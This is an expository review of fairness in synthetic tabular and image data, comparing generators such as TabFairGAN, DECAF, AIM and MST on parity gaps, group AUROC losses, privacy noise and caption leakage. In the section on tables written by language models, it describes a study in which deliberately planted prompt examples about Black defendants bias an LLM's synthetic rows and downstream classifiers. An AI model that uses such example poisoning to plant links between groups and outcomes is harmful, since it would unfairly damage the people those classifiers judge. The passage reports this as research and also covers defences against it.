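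Newer generators can reach a tiny parity gap but greatly lower the AUROC. In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o 200 records from the successor database MIMIC-IV and asked it for similar but fair ones. For a classifier predicting stays of more than four days, the parity gap between white and black patients fell from 0.065 with real training data to 0.001 with the synthetic data, but the AUROC fell from 0.851 to 0.644. A classifier that is poor at telling long stays from short ones has little information with which to treat groups differently, so its small gap is weak evidence of fairness. DECAF, a generator that uses assumptions about which variables cause which, did better overall in the same test, with a gap of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.816.

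*Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models* (Alattal, Draghi and colleagues, 2026) compares DECAF and three other neural generators with BayesBoost, which models the links between columns as a network of probabilities and oversamples patients whose outcomes are hard to predict. On two health data sets, the neural generators often made groups' error rates less equal, in some settings moving the ratio between them away from the ideal of 1 by more than 100%. BayesBoost preserved fairness best and produced the most useful data. A random forest trained on its records reached an accuracy of up to 0.88, against 0.54 to 0.55 with the GAN-based generators.

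## Income and court records: parity in the data and in the predictions

A generator can close the parity gap in its synthetic labels while a classifier trained on those labels still has a parity gap in its predictions for real people. The intensive-care results did not show which of the two gaps had closed. Two public datasets, Adult and COMPAS, show how much the gaps can differ.

The Adult dataset, which Aalmoes and colleagues used, contains 1994 US census records for 48,842 people, with an income above $50,000 as the outcome. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women earned that much, a gap of just under 0.20. COMPAS contains records that ProPublica collected on defendants in Broward County, Florida. *TabFairGAN* (Rajabi and Garibay, 2021) kept 16,267 Black and white defendants and used a score of 5 or more out of 10 from the COMPAS software as the outcome, with a gap of 0.258 between the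 groups. A classifier that does well on these labels has learned to imitate the software, which is a different task from predicting who will reoffend.

### Equal rates in the data, unequal predictions

TabFairGAN is a GAN that first learns to imitate the real records, then continues training with a penalty on the parity gap in the generated labels. Rajabi and Garibay trained a decision tree on its output and tested it on real people's records. They also used records of a bank's marketing calls, with age as the sensitive attribute, and records of law students, with race as the sensitive attribute.

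| | Gap in real labels | Gap in synthetic labels | Gap in predictions for real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.195 | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| Bank marketing | 0.126 | 0.001 | 0.060 |
| COMPAS | 0.258 | 0.009 | 0.208 |
| Law school | 0.302 | 0.024 | 0.153 |

The synthetic labels are close to parity in all four tables, but the parity gap in the predictions ranges from 0.060 to 0.208. The decision tree's accuracy fell from 0.816 to 0.773 on Adult and from 0.903 to 0.860 on COMPAS. Rajabi and Garibay do not give the parity gap for a tree trained on real data, so the generator's contribution to the gap is unknown.

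Training runs also varied widely around the averages in the second column. On COMPAS, the gap of 0.009 has a standard deviation of 0.102 over five runs, so a typical run missed parity by about 0.1 in one direction or the other. The published formula may be the reason, because its penalty is signed and keeps rewarding the generator for raising the disadvantaged group's rate even after that rate has passed the other group's.

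Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, reproduced some of these results with different penalty weights. For most weights, the synthetic labels had a small parity gap, but the predictions for real people had a large one. With a very small penalty, however, the labels were not close to parity. With a very large one, the generator gave nearly everyone the most common outcome, which leaves a classifier trained on such data little to learn.

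### Why the parity disappears

Suppose a table of 1,000 men and 1,000 women has one other column, for whether each person works long hours. In the real data, 60% of the men and 20% of the women do. Regardless of sex, 60% of people who work long hours have high incomes, compared with 10% of the rest. A classifier that predicts a high income whenever the probability is above 50% therefore predicts one for everyone who works long hours, and its parity gap is 0.40.

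Two generators could produce equal incomes for men and women in different ways:

| | Men with long hours | Women with long hours | Men with high incomes | Women with high incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 600 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Generator that changes hours | 400 | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Generator that changes incomes | 600 | 200 | 400 | 400 |

The generator that changes hours preserves the link between hours and income, so a classifier trained on its output again flags everyone with long hours. As in the earlier case where a publisher fills in the sensitive attribute at random, the predictions look fair among the synthetic people, with 40% of each sex flagged, but the parity gap among real people is still 0.40.

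The generator that changes incomes gives high incomes to 80% of the women with long hours and 30% of the other women. The first share is still above 50% and the second still below it, so the classifier flags the same people and the gap is again 0.40. However, a classifier that uses the sex column now gives real men and real women the same average probability of a high income, 40%. With the generator that changes hours, the averages are 40% for men and 20% for women.

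A group's average predicted probability depends on how many of its members have each combination of column values and on the probability the classifier assigns to each combination. If the synthetic data preserve the real links between sex and the other columns, and a well-trained classifier uses the sex column, its average for real women equals the share of synthetic women with high incomes. Parity in the labels then produces parity in the average probabilities, though a threshold can still produce unequal decisions. If the user deletes the sex column, the averages in the example become 48% for men and 32% for women.

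Loukas and Chung (2023), in *Demographic Parity*, turn this reasoning into a method. They look for the distribution that is closest to the real data while keeping the outcome unrelated to the sensitive attributes. Both the attributes and the outcome must keep their real links to the other columns. Keeping the outcome's links preserves accuracy, but it also means that a classifier without the sensitive columns will learn the same rule from the synthetic data as from the real data, with the same parity gap.

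Rajabi and Garibay attribute the large COMPAS gap to a proxy for ethnicity, the defendants' supervision level, which has a correlation of 0.757 with the risk score. That correlation shows that supervision level predicts the score, but not that it is linked to ethnicity, as a proxy must be. If courts set the supervision level according to the score, it nearly duplicates the score, and a classifier could recover most of the software's gap from it.

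### Methods that carry parity into predictions

Two studies involving researchers at MOSTLY AI, a company that sells synthetic-data software, report more success. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup, 2021) added a parity penalty to an existing generator and produced 50 synthetic versions of Adult. The ratio of women's high-income rate to men's rose from 0.33 to 0.88. A logistic regression tested on real people gave men and women nearly the same distribution of scores, but the paper shows this only in a graph and gives no parity gap.

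Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.1%, AUROC from 0.912 to 0.883 and F1 from 67.0 to 59.8. Accuracy reflects little of the loss, as it did for deaths in intensive care, because about three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset have low incomes.

In *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), all of MOSTLY AI, aim for parity at every threshold. They estimate each synthetic person's probability of a high income, then apply a linear function to the women's probabilities so that their distribution matches the men's. They draw each woman's label at random according to her new probability. Women's ranking relative to each other barely changes, so a classifier trained on these labels can still tell likely high earners from others within each sex.

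It can do this only by taking sex into account, because it must give different scores to a real man and a real woman who are otherwise alike. One common definition of fairness, which van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues (2021) call fairness through unawareness, forbids using the sensitive attribute in this way. Their generator, DECAF, can satisfy either that definition or full parity. It needs a causal graph, which is a diagram of which columns influence which. A separate network generates each column from the columns that influence it. To cut the link from sex to income, DECAF gives the income network a randomly drawn sex in place of the person's own. Links are cut after training, so a publisher can make several versions of the data with different links cut.

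Van Breugel and colleagues prove that the best classifier will have no parity gap among real people if every column that helps to predict income in the synthetic data is unrelated to sex in the real data. In the example, long hours are related to sex, so DECAF would cut their link to income, and the classifier would have nothing left to predict from.

The same drawback appears in real data. In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) applied DECAF's cuts to ten generators of different kinds and measured the gap on held-out data from real people. The table includes two of these kinds: TabPFN, a model pretrained on tables, and marginals-based generators, which reproduce how often pairs of values occur together.

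| | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECAF, Adult | 0.180 | 0.001 | 0.807 | 0.672 |
| TabPFN with DECAF's cuts, Adult | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.846 | 0.489 |
| Marginals-based with DECAF's cuts, Adult | 0.210 | 0.103 | 0.794 | 0.640 |
| Krchova and colleagues, Adult | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.929 | 0.889 |
| Krchova and colleagues, Dutch census | 0.289 | 0.018 | 0.913 | 0.862 |

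"Before" refers to a classifier trained on real data, except in the two rows from Golob and colleagues, where it refers to one trained on synthetic data without cuts. Krchova and colleagues average the gap over 101 thresholds from 0 to 1. Everybody or nobody passes at thresholds near 0 and 1, which lowers the average, so their gaps are not directly comparable with the others.

With TabPFN, the cuts removed most of the gap by making the classifier no better than guessing. Golob and colleagues found the same with diffusion models, where the AUROC was 0.493 and the gap was 0.025. An ordinary check of the synthetic table would not have revealed the damage, because the cuts changed the distance between the real and synthetic distributions of column pairs by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all ten generators.

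The milder cuts give less consistent results. In the 2021 study, removing only the direct link from sex to income reduced DECAF's gap on Adult from 0.198 to 0.054. In the 2026 study, the same cut reduced the average gap of four GANs, including DECAF, only from 0.164 to 0.144. The two studies used different graphs and classifiers.

Krchova and colleagues reported a much smaller drop in AUROC, part of which came from the synthesis itself. Uncorrected synthetic data lowered the AUROC on Adult from 0.929 to 0.920. With the correction at half strength, the gap was 0.094 and the AUROC 0.911. An independent replication would be valuable because the company sells the kind of generator it tested.

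### Small gaps from few positive predictions

Some generators reduce the parity gap without being designed to. In *Transitioning from Real to Synthetic Data* (2021), Gupta, Bhatt and Pandey of Mastercard trained random forests on Adult and on the output of four generators, then tested them on 11,316 real people. PATE-GAN is the only one of the four generators with differential privacy. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's prediction counts.

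| Training data | Men predicted to earn over $50,000 | Women predicted to earn over $50,000 | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 27.7% | 9.5% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| CTGAN | 9.6% | 4.7% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| GaussianCopula | 17.3% | 4.1% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| CopulaGAN | 4.0% | 3.3% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| PATE-GAN | 62.4% | 17.8% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

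CopulaGAN has the smallest gaps because its classifier predicts a high income for only 426 people, although 2,758 of those tested had one. It therefore found at most 15% of the high earners. Gupta and colleagues recommend synthetic data with weaker correlations between columns because such data makes classifiers fairer. But weak correlations also leave a classifier little to learn from, and this one mostly predicted low incomes.

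PATE-GAN shows the opposite effect. Its classifier predicts high incomes for 48% of people, about twice the true share, which inflates the parity gap. The ratio between the sexes is only slightly worse than with real data, at 0.28 against 0.34. But the errors are much more unequal than with real data, with an odds gap of 0.39, so PATE-GAN did amplify bias, though less than its parity gap suggests. Gupta and colleagues blame both the added noise and the high correlations in the generated columns. Golob and colleagues, however, found that privacy protection did not make their synthetic data less fair.

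GaussianCopula lowered the parity gap from 0.18 to 0.13 but raised the odds gap from 0.11 to 0.16.

Gupta and colleagues also report a parity ratio, which they consider fair between 0.8 and 1.25. Their figure for real data is 0.80, but the ratio calculated from the counts of high-income predictions is 0.34. The published figure matches the counts only if it compares predictions of low income, which 72% of men and 90% of women received. With a ratio of 0.80, the classifier trained on real data would just pass the 80 percent rule, even though women receive the favourable prediction about a third as often as men.

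### Bt-GAN on the same two tables

Ramachandranpillai and colleagues tested Bt-GAN on Adult and COMPAS as well as on hospital records, with these gaps:

| | Adult, AUROC gap | Adult, parity gap | COMPAS, AUROC gap | COMPAS, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.198 | 0.121 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| FairGAN | 0.089 | 0.097 | 0.045 | 0.205 |
| DECAF | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| Bt-GAN | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

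FairGAN appears to remove four fifths of the AUROC gap on COMPAS but only a fifth of the parity gap. The example of the 2,000 patients showed that this is possible.

However, the figure of 0.205 may not come from FairGAN. The TabFairGAN paper reports the same gap, 0.205 ± 0.055, for real COMPAS data repaired with Feldman and colleagues' method. The gap of 0.121 ± 0.024 for real Adult data also matches that method's result in the TabFairGAN paper, and it is well below the 0.18 to 0.20 that other studies report. The precision and recall listed for real COMPAS data equal the accuracy and F1 of Rajabi and Garibay's decision tree. The parity gaps of DECAF and FairGAN on Adult match those in the DECAF paper.

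So many matches, including the margins, suggest that Ramachandranpillai and colleagues copied figures from earlier papers and put some in the wrong rows. If so, the table compares methods tested with different classifiers, and the contrast between FairGAN's two COMPAS gaps is not evidence that the measures disagree. Bt-GAN's own figures have no such match, but it is again unclear whether they come from real or synthetic people.

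### Tables written by language models

A language model can generate synthetic records from examples in its prompt, without training on the real table. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports a test of whether the generated rows copy a link between group and outcome in those examples. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues used four open models, from Mistral-7B to Qwen-70B, with 20 to 100 examples in the prompt, and generated 5,000 rows for each setting.

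One experiment on Adult kept the high-income rate among men in the examples at 50% and varied the rate among women. The prompt asked for equal numbers of men and women. In the synthetic rows, the rate among women rose in proportion to their rate in the examples, and the rate among men stayed near 50%. The effect was stronger with 80 examples than with 20, and of the four models, Qwen-70B showed it most strongly.

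As the number of examples grew, the output moved closer to the examples and further from what the model wrote without any. The model was copying the examples, and whether this amplifies bias relative to the real data depends on which records are in the prompt. When Recasens and colleagues repeatedly drew 80 real COMPAS records at random, the gap between Black defendants and the others was between −0.35 and 0.11 in 95% of the samples. An analyst who puts one such sample in a prompt may therefore get thousands of rows with a wide gap that is due largely to chance.

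The models also copied patterns that an analyst can miss by measuring the sex and race gaps separately. In another experiment, the researchers raised the rate of high incomes among Black women and white men in the examples and lowered it among white women and Black men. Granite-8B, the model whose results they show for this test, reproduced the pattern, again more strongly with more examples. When the four groups are equally large, such changes can cancel out in both the sex gap and the race gap, so an analyst has to compare all four groups.

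Someone who supplies some of the examples can deliberately link a group to an outcome. For COMPAS, Recasens and colleagues wrote records of Black defendants who reoffended, with plausible values in the other columns, such as three to eight earlier offences. They report that classifiers trained on the resulting synthetic rows were less fair to the targeted group, while overall performance stayed high. Cleaning the examples or adding instructions to the prompt reduced the disparity. But even when the rows had equal outcome rates across groups, the planted links among the other columns remained, and a classifier can learn from them.

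## Census records: which groups lose AUROC

Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers on both real and synthetic records, so unlike Rajabi and Garibay, they can isolate how much of a gap comes from the generator. They used the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and measured how much AUROC each group lost when synthetic records replaced the real ones.

### Comparing losses between groups

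For each group, the analyst scores both classifiers on the same real people and calculates

change = utility of the synthetic-trained classifier − utility of the real-trained classifier

The generator has no disparate impact if the changes in utility for any two groups differ by no more than a tolerance, which the user sets according to the harm at stake. Utility can be AUROC, accuracy or any other score. Users who don't train a classifier can instead measure how closely the synthetic records resemble the real ones.

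With AUROC as the utility, the test amounts to comparing two AUROC gaps. If a₁ and a₂ are the AUROCs of the real-trained classifier in two groups, and b₁ and b₂ those of the synthetic-trained one, then

(b₁ − a₁) − (b₂ − a₂) = (b₁ − b₂) − (a₁ − a₂)

The left side is the difference between the groups' changes, and the right side is the growth of the AUROC gap. In one of the census tests, the classifier trained on synthetic data had an AUROC 1.78 points higher for white men than for black men, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The classifier trained on real data already had a gap of 0.94 points, so the synthetic data added 0.84 points.

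Some gap would probably remain even with unlimited, representative data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible predictor generally performs unequally across groups whose characteristics or outcomes are distributed differently. If many people in one group earn close to the income threshold, for example, any classifier will find that group harder. When they predicted income from the American Community Survey, differences in the other recorded characteristics explained more of the unequal performance between racial and ethnic groups than in a second task, predicting who had public health insurance. A single AUROC gap is therefore weak evidence about the generator, but a change in the gap can be attributed to the switch from real to synthetic training data.

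### Generators built from small tables

All the generators that Andrey and colleagues tested are probabilistic graphical models. Such a model links the columns that it treats as directly related and counts how often each combination of their values occurs. It then draws synthetic people from the probabilities that these counts imply. Two columns without a link can affect each other only through the columns between them. The generators differ in how many links they allow:

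- MST joins the columns in a tree, so that only one path connects any two of them.
- PrivBayes generates a person column by column, and each column can depend on a few earlier ones. A stricter privacy setting allows fewer.
- GreedyBayes is a version of PrivBayes without privacy noise, in which a column can depend on at most two, three or four others.
- AIM counts combinations of up to three columns and chooses step by step which ones to count.

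A tree can leave out many of the dependencies in the data. Suppose occupation depends on both education and race, but the tree links occupation only to education, and race only to place of residence. Synthetic black people would then get roughly the occupations of everyone with their education. In a data set with ten white people for each black person, those are mostly the occupations of white people.

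### Privacy noise

MST, PrivBayes and AIM normally satisfy differential privacy, which limits what an outsider can learn about any one person from the output. Let D be a data set and D′ the same data set with one more person. A randomised method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number δ is a tiny allowance for failure, and ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, one person's presence can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 2.7. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, and at ε = 100 it is so large that the guarantee means almost nothing. The guarantee also covers everything that people later compute from the synthetic records alone, as Angelozzi and Arcolezi explain, so anyone can train classifiers on them without using up more of the budget.

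The generators achieve this by adding random noise to their counts. The simplest method adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4/ε to each count. Each table uses up part of the privacy budget, so a generator that divides ε = 1 equally among 20 tables has 0.05 for each, and the standard deviation rises to 28. That is small next to a count of 2,000 white men in some occupation but larger than a count of 20 black men. Everyone receives the same protection, but the smallest groups lose the most accuracy.

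### Four artificial populations

Andrey and colleagues set out to separate three sources of unequal error: noise, models too simple for one group's patterns, and samples too small to estimate those patterns. They invented populations with six yes-or-no columns, one of which divided people into two groups, and gave each generator 40,000 records. In the base version, the groups were equally large, but one had a slightly more complicated pattern. They then made that group only 10% of the population, gave it a still more complicated pattern, or did both. They repeated each version with ten sets of random probabilities.

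They measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and synthetic probabilities. It equals the share of records that would have to change for the two distributions to match. They calculated it for each group and subtracted one group's distance from the other's.

When one group was small, every generator without noise reproduced it less well than the large one. For PrivBayes at ε = 100 the difference was below 0.01, but the small group always did worse. When the groups were equally large and one had a more complicated pattern, the generators that could not express that pattern did worse on that group. MST and GreedyBayes with two dependencies per column nearly always did. For these generators, the disadvantages of being small and having the more complicated pattern added up.

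AIM without noise could express every pattern, and a complicated pattern alone did not lead to unequal errors. But when the group with the complicated pattern was also small, its errors were larger than small size alone produced, probably because AIM chose links that suited the majority.

Noise affected AIM in a similar way. At ε = 1, AIM reproduced the complicated group less well even when the groups were equally large, which did not happen without noise. Noise had no visible effect on MST, whose errors came almost entirely from the tree. A looser privacy setting did not always help. At ε = 10 and 100, a stopping rule in AIM ended its search for links too early on these small tables, and the synthetic data were less accurate than at ε = 1.

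### Losses by race and sex

The census test used nearly 490,000 records of white and black residents of the five most populous states. In each of ten random splits, the generators were trained on 80% of the records and produced 500,000 synthetic people. Classifiers trained on real or synthetic people then predicted whether someone had a high income, and were tested on a tenth of the real records. The classifier trained on real people also used the remaining tenth, which the generators never saw, so this extra data may explain a small part of each AUROC loss.

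The table gives the main results, all multiplied by 100. The "error" rows give the total variation distance between real and synthetic records, averaged over all pairs of columns. The first row is the sum of the published AUROCs of the classifiers trained on synthetic data and their published losses.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, trained on real records | 88.16 | 89.11 | 87.22 | 87.79 |
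| AIM, ε = 1: error | 2.86 | 3.03 | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| AIM, ε = 1: AUROC lost | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AIM, no noise: AUROC lost | 0.74 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.48 |
| MST, ε = 1: error | 7.85 | 7.19 | 16.32 | 16.59 |
| MST, ε = 1: AUROC lost | 7.93 | 10.35 | 8.03 | 9.95 |
| MST, no noise: AUROC lost | 7.94 | 10.36 | 8.02 | 9.93 |

With AIM at ε = 1, black people lost more AUROC than white people of the same sex. The AUROC gap between white and black men grew from 0.94 to 1.78 points, and the gap between white and black women grew from 1.32 to 1.67. White women also lost more than white men, but this narrowed the gap between them, because white women started 0.95 points ahead and ended 0.59 ahead. The definition of disparate impact ignores the sign, as an unsigned parity gap does, so narrowing a gap by 0.36 points counts the same as widening it by 0.36.

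Most of the AUROC loss with AIM remained without the noise. Noise added 0.46 points to the loss for white men, 0.48 for white women, 0.70 for black men and 0.43 for black women. These figures are rough, because the version without noise also differs in when it stops choosing tables. At ε = 1, black men lost only 0.13 points more than black women, and each test set contained only about 2,200 people from each group. Andrey and colleagues say that the standard deviations are low but do not report them, so it is safer not to rank the two groups.

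MST's error is about twice as large for black people as for white people, but the AUROC loss depends on sex, at about 8 points for men and 10 for women. With real training data, women had a higher AUROC than men of the same race, and with MST's data they had a lower one. White men went from 0.95 points behind white women to 1.47 points ahead, a change of 2.42 points. Testing only the synthetic-trained classifier would show just the 1.47-point gap. Noise made almost no difference, as in the artificial populations.

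The two measures can diverge because a classifier depends mainly on the links between income and the columns that predict it. A generator can badly distort a column unrelated to income while barely lowering AUROC. That might explain why race has so little effect on the AUROC loss with MST, but not why women lose more. That may be because the few columns MST's tree connects closely to income predict men's incomes better than women's.

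The ranking of the groups also depends on the score. The next table gives the losses with AIM at ε = 1 for four of them. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises, over all thresholds, what share of the people flagged really have high incomes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Both accuracy and balanced accuracy use a threshold of 0.5.

| Points lost | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
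|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 1.48 | 2.75 | 2.91 | 2.92 |
| Accuracy | 1.40 | 1.58 | 2.24 | 1.49 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 0.77 |

Whether AIM harms black women more than white men depends on the metric. White men lose the least AUROC, and black women lose among the most. By accuracy, black women lose only slightly more than white men. By balanced accuracy, white men lose the most and black women the least.

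### One generator per group

If a generator chooses links that suit the majority, an obvious remedy is to fit a separate generator to each group. Andrey and colleagues tried this with all four methods. They used 1% of the privacy budget for noisy counts of the group sizes. Each generator could use the full remaining 99%, because each person's record is used to fit only one generator. At ε = 1, the noise in a group's size has a standard deviation of about 141 people, which is less than 1% of the roughly 18,000 black men in the training data.

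The table gives the AUROC losses.

| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 10, one generator for all | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| AIM, ε = 10, one per group | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| AIM, ε = 1, one generator for all | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| AIM, ε = 1, one per group | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 100, one generator for all | 1.53 | 1.89 | 2.18 | 2.28 |
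| PrivBayes, ε = 100, one per group | 0.85 | 1.12 | 3.41 | 2.82 |
| MST, ε = 10, one generator for all | 7.89 | 10.37 | 8.05 | 9.97 |
| MST, ε = 10, one per group | 7.30 | 12.65 | 15.91 | 11.58 |

For AIM at ε = 10, separate generators reduced the loss in every group, most for black women. At ε = 1 they increased the loss for black people. A generator for one small group has to estimate everything from that group's records, including patterns it could have learned from the whole population, and the noise is large relative to the group's counts.

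With PrivBayes at ε = 100, separate generators reduced the AUROC loss for white people and increased it for black people. With MST, they helped only white men. Oddly, fitting a separate MST tree to black men halved the error in pairs of columns, from 16.05 to 7.80, but nearly doubled their AUROC loss. Noise cannot be the main reason, since the loss was 16.17 points without any. Andrey and colleagues suggest that the separate models miss some information that matters for predicting income, which a model of the whole population captures better. Judging the generators by how closely their records resemble the real ones would have favoured the version that was much worse for training.

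### Private generators and the size of groups

The census tests measure how well classifiers perform on each group, but not whether the synthetic data contain the right number of its members. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) measured both. They tested PrivBayes and two private GANs, PATE-GAN and DP-WGAN, on Adult, Texas hospital discharges, shoppers' purchases and handwritten digits. For each setting, they trained ten generators, drew ten data sets from each, and trained logistic regressions on the data sets.

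PrivBayes made group sizes more equal as the privacy setting became stricter, which is the "Robin Hood" effect in the paper's title. It changes any count that the noise made negative to zero. This removes some of the downward errors but none of the upward ones, so small counts grow on average. PATE-GAN made group sizes less equal, which is the "Matthew" effect. It divides the real records among many networks, whose noisy votes train the network that judges the generator, and those networks see mostly members of the larger groups. When women were less than 10% of the Adult records, PATE-GAN produced hardly any women at most privacy settings. In the test on digits, the researchers removed 90% of the eights, and PATE-GAN then produced no eights, even without noise.

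Classifiers trained on the synthetic data usually lost more accuracy in the small group than in the large one, whether the synthetic data made the group sizes more or less equal. Measuring this loss required a comparison with a classifier trained on the real data. On Adult, that classifier was more accurate for women than for men even when women were the minority, so an accuracy gap in women's favour could have hidden their larger loss. Ganev and colleagues also trained classifiers on the real records, adding privacy noise during training, and the small groups were harmed similarly. The harm therefore comes from privacy noise in general, not only from its use in synthetic data.

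At ε = 0.1 and below, PATE-GAN also created a link between sex and outcome that was absent from the real records. Ganev and colleagues had selected those records so that half of each sex had the positive outcome. Gupta and colleagues found the largest parity gap with the same generator, but their real records already had a wide gap.

Small groups do not always lose the most AUROC. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) applied the change-in-AUROC design to photographs of faces. They compared a private image generator with the same generator trained without noise, so imitation alone could not explain the difference. Classifiers trained on the synthetic faces predicted characteristics such as age and race for real photographs. On the FairFace collection at ε = 10, rarer groups lost more AUROC (a correlation of −0.73 between a group's frequency and its loss). On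 CelebA, which contains celebrity photographs, the correlation was only −0.08. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise does more damage to characteristics visible in only a small part of the face, such as glasses or a smile.

At ε = 1 the correlation on FairFace disappeared, but the average AUROC had fallen from 0.872 to 0.514, barely better than guessing. When every group's AUROC is close to chance, it is hard to tell from the losses which group is more vulnerable. The paper also counts people in their twenties among the exceptions, because this large group lost more than 20% of its AUROC. But the average loss on FairFace was 32% at ε = 10 and 41% at ε = 1, so a loss above 20% is not unusual by itself.

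### What AUROC by group misses

The change in AUROC is a good measure of how well a classifier still ranks people within each group, but it can miss other changes that matter as much to those people.

Suppose a generator copies the census perfectly except that it halves the probability of a high income for black women, whatever their other characteristics. A good classifier trained on this copy, with race and sex as inputs, will halve their scores without changing their order, so their AUROC loss is zero and the generator passes the test. But a black woman with a 60% chance of a high income gets a score of 0.3, and no black woman scores above 0.5, so a bank that lends only to people above that threshold would lend to none of them.

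This example has two separate faults, one in the selection rates, which the parity gap measures, and one in calibration. A score is calibrated within a group if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that 30% of members with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best possible classifier that knows people's groups is calibrated in each of them. When the outcome is more common in one group than in another, however, this classifier's selection rates and error rates will generally differ between groups. An analyst therefore cannot expect all the measures to reach zero together, which is another reason to compare each one with its value for a classifier trained on real data. A classifier that fits the data badly can still be calibrated.

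AUROC by group also doesn't detect some fairness repairs. Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared eight ways of making classifiers trained on AIM's records fairer. Two of the three most reliable methods change the yes-or-no decisions after the classifier has scored everyone. One reverses decisions close to the threshold, and the other changes some decisions at random, with different probabilities for each group. Neither changes the scores, so each group's AUROC stays the same. The third, which gives training records different weights, mainly reduced the parity gap and did little for the equal-opportunity gap.

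As with the 2,000 patients, the per-group AUROCs still leave out how the model ranks people from different groups against each other. If the four groups in the census test had equal shares of high earners, only about 42% of the pairs in the overall AUROC would be two people from the same group. Kallus and Zhou, whose COMPAS comparison is discussed above, found a similar pattern on Adult. AUROC was higher among Black people (0.923) than among white people (0.898), but a Black high earner outranked a white low earner 86.5% of the time, while a white high earner outranked a Black low earner 94.4% of the time.

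Kallus and Zhou also rescaled the scores of the disadvantaged group without changing the order within it. On COMPAS, this changed the two cross-group figures from 0.604 and 0.813 to 0.724 and 0.716, and the overall AUROC fell from 0.743 to 0.730. The AUROC within each race did not change, so measuring it alone would have missed both the problem and the repair. They offer this as an illustration and doubt that adjusting risk scores is always appropriate. Measuring the cross-group figures is less contentious, and in the census test it would need no new training because both classifiers have already scored the same people.

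## Image captions: leakage in free text

The parity gap and the AUROC gap both need a fixed label to count or rank, and captions do not have one. A captioning model can describe a woman as "cooking", "making dinner" or "standing at a stove". An analyst who compares how often one of these phrases is used for women and for men will miss the others. A leakage test does not require choosing phrases in advance. The attacker predicts the gender of the person in the photograph from the whole caption, so it can use any difference in wording.

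### How LIC works

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, adapted the leakage test from photographs to sentences. Their measure is LIC, short for Leakage for Image Captioning. An analyst calculates it for one captioning model in five steps:

1. Collect human captions and the model's captions for photographs of men and women in equal numbers. Replace every word that reveals gender, such as "woman" or "his", with a neutral placeholder.
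2. Replace each word in the human captions that the model never uses with a marker for unknown words. Human captions have a richer vocabulary, which would otherwise make them look more revealing.
3. Train one attacker on the human captions and another on the model's captions. Each consists of an encoder, which turns a sentence into numbers, and a small classifier that guesses gender from those numbers.
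4. Score both attackers on captions they have not seen. A wrong guess scores 0, and a correct one scores the attacker's confidence in it, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Average the scores and multiply by 100.
5. Subtract the score for human captions from the score for the model's captions. A positive LIC means that the model's wording reveals more about gender than human wording does.

An attacker that has learned nothing is right half the time with a confidence of 0.5, so it scores 25, not 50. LIC points are therefore not percentage points of accuracy. If we treat each yes-or-no label at the hospital as a one-word caption, an attacker with accurate confidences scores 30.3 on the real labels and 43.0 on the predictions of the synthetic-trained classifier. LIC is 12.7, but the attacker's accuracy rises by only 10 points.

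Weighting by confidence also raises the scores of overconfident attackers. One that guesses at random with 90% confidence scores 45, which is within the range of 43.2 to 51.3 that Hirota and colleagues found for nine captioning models. *ImageCaptioner2* (Bakr, Sun and colleagues, 2023) scored the same attackers with and without confidence weighting. Amplification was slightly negative for eight of the nine models, between −0.65 and −0.47, when only correct guesses counted, but positive for all nine, between 0.33 and 3.07, when guesses were weighted by confidence, as in LIC. For most models, the attackers were thus more confident on the models' captions than on human ones, but no more accurate. Bakr and colleagues conclude that confidence is the better signal of bias. But models also write more uniform sentences than people do, which may make an attacker more confident without making it more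 accurate.

In the original tests, LIC was positive for all nine models, ranging from 3.7 to 11.8. The model with the highest score used an "equalizer", a training method that makes the model choose gendered words based on the person and not the surroundings. The equalizer reduced the share of captions with the wrong gender from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8. Hirota and colleagues suggest that once the model has chosen a gender, it tends to add words typical of that gender even when the image does not support them. Gender errors depend on the words that LIC removes, so neither measure can replace the other.

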